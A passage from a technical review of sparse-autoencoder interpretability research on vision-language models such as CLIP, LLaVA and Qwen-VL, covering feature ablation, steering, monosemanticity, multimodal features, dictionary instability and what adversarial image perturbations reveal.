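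Accuracy was 68.25% for the original CLIP, 64.82% with all features on, and 0.1% (chance) with all of them off. Switching off the top features of each class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random features, or of features common to the whole dataset, made little difference unless many were switched off. CLIP therefore depends on a fairly small set of features for each class, at least at this layer.

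The reverse test, which keeps only a class's top features, is weaker evidence because those features appear to be chosen using the image's true label. The edit therefore removes most evidence for other classes and partly reveals the correct class.

SAEs can also change what a VLM reports seeing. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, inserted an SAE between CLIP and the projector of LLaVA-1.5 7B and set one feature to a fixed value at every image token. Given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, the model wrote one about pencils when they raised a "pencil" feature. When they set a "knife" feature to a negative value, the model left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mentioned the strawberries.

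They also steered ten features, one at a time, while asking for one-word answers about 1,000 ImageNet photos, and used CLIP to compare each answer with the pictures that most activate the steered feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.211 to 0.263. That increase is about half the gap between random pairs of pictures and class names, which score 0.185, and correct pairs, which score 0.283. Ten features are too few to say how often this works.

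Most features have little effect by themselves. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised features one at a time in CLIP ViT-B/32 and measured how much the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 passed their threshold, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to one concept. The features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while single neurons reached about 50. But they sampled a quarter of each, or roughly 12,000 features and 190 neurons. The neurons reached more words per unit, so the SAE's advantage comes from having more units.

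Whether SAEs steer better than simpler methods is also in dispute for language models. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperform them, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can beat such baselines on the same benchmark. In image classification, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) amplified whichever SAE features were already active in an image, without using labels. This can improve CLIP's accuracy, but can harm it when the SAE reconstructs that kind of image badly. For ImageNet classes in LLaVA-NeXT, the 20-feature vectors were easier to interpret than the class averages they approximate, but only matched them at steering.

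### Features against single neurons

One reason to train an SAE is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-NeXT by showing expert raters examples that activate a feature or neuron at different strengths, with images and text shown separately. The raters described each feature or neuron, or marked it as uninterpretable. The SAE features were only slightly more interpretable than the neurons, and both were largely interpretable at every layer.

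The samples were small, apparently 25 features and 50 neurons per layer. If 80% of the features are interpretable, a sample of 25 has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the slight advantage could be chance. The similar results still weaken the case for SAEs, because neurons can be examined without training an SAE first.

Pach and colleagues found a far larger gap in CLIP's image encoder. Their monosemanticity score for a neuron is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate it. The best original neuron in each layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Comparing only the best scores favours a large SAE, but about 90% of the features outscored the original neurons even when the SAE was no wider than the layer. When people were asked which of two sets of images looked more focused on one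 thing, their choice matched the score 79% of the time, rising to 93.5% when the scores were far apart.

The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. An ordinary neuron is somewhat active on almost every image, so its score counts nearly all pairs of images, most of them unrelated. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so most pairs don't count toward its score. By contrast, a rater looking for a pattern among the activating examples may find one for either a neuron or an SAE feature. The networks also differ: one study examined a language decoder and the other CLIP's summary token.

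Image features may be less clean than text features. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. For example, a feature for a park bench also responded to patches of grass. Adding a training penalty that treats related neighbouring patches as a group raised the overlap between features and the matching image regions from 0.516 to 0.594. When a class direction is split into sparse features, even a feature with a clean label may therefore partly represent the background.

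### Features that respond to both images and text

The raters in Rajaram and colleagues' study also judged whether a feature's image examples and text examples showed the same concept, which would make it multimodal. The share of multimodal features rose with depth for both SAE features and neurons, but a much larger share of neurons than of SAE features responded only to text. The rise with depth agrees with other evidence that image tokens come to resemble text in later layers, although a rater can see a match between loosely related examples.

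Olson and colleagues studied ImageNet classes in LLaVA-1.5. For clocks, they asked the model "What is a clock?" without an image and recorded the most active 1% of features in a middle layer. They then showed it a photo of a clock, asked for a description that did not name the object, and recorded the features active during the reply. For most classes they examined, many of the same features were active in both cases.

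This overlap is weak evidence about image tokens, because both sets of features come from text. When the model writes about a clock, it processes words about clocks in both cases, however the image tokens represented the clock. A test of whether words and images share a code would compare the features of the word with those of the photo's own tokens. Olson and colleagues call their result preliminary and qualitative.

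Another count gives a much smaller overlap. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger VLM described the images and the texts that activate each feature, and they called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. They found 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features. The multimodal count depends on the similarity cut-off, with 223 features at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9. It may also be too high, because the larger VLM saw each image with its accompanying text and each text with its accompanying image, which could make the descriptions more alike.

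A low count also doesn't show that a VLM represents pictures and words separately. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and text vectors of CLIP-type models. A baseball feature for images and one for text tended to be active on the same image–caption pairs, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. They proved that, for a simplified SAE and very sparse features, a large enough dictionary reconstructs best when it gives two features to a concept whose image and text directions differ. Two features can therefore represent the same concept in the model, much as the nearly perpendicular emotion vectors from text and images had similar effects on Qwen3-VL.

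SAEs recover some of the class hierarchy too. For each SAE feature of the image encoder DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found the smallest WordNet category that contains all the ImageNet classes on which the feature is active, and computed the fraction of that category's classes that activate it. Among 491,520 features from all layers, 479 scored above 0.99, including single-class features, which score 1 automatically. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions did. Ninety features in layer 36 covered whole groups such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships. These features are few and come from an encoder trained without text, so they don't show that LLaVA's decoder has a general "dog" feature in addition to its features for breeds.

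### Different dictionaries for the same activations

An SAE's features depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Many unshared features were still interpretable, so each SAE had missed some interpretable features that the other found.

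SAEs with the ReLU and penalty described above, the type in Rajaram and colleagues' study, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features. More data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference's rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes. The LLaVA-NeXT SAEs were trained on 1.5 billion tokens, but good reconstruction doesn't establish that their features are reproducible.

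If a second SAE gave a different list of 20 features for "pizza minus dog", the list would depend on the SAE as much as on the model. The two sets of features might still span the same few dimensions, in which case the steering result would hold and only the labels would be arbitrary. Training two SAEs on the same layer and rebuilding the same 50 class differences from each would show whether the features differ and whether they span the same dimensions.

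Rajaram and colleagues also report a case where the dictionary failed. They used gradient descent to find small pixel changes that made the model favour a chosen class over the image's original one for a single prompt. The resulting activation change usually involved hundreds of features, and those that changed most looked random and unrelated to either class. The same pixel changes often failed with other prompts.

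An attack on an image can change the model's answer from one class to another without a matching change in the SAE features for those classes, which limits how well sparse features explain a class. The SAE may be at fault, since it was trained on ordinary photographs and may reconstruct altered ones badly. The mismatch could also come from the attack, which only has to change the score of a word for one prompt and need not make the rest of the network's activations resemble those for the new class. Replacing the activations for the attacked image with the SAE's reconstruction would help to tell these explanations apart. If the model still gave the wrong class, the SAE would contain the directions that the attack uses, spread thinly over many features. If the original answer came back, the attack would work through a part of the activations that the SAE leaves out.
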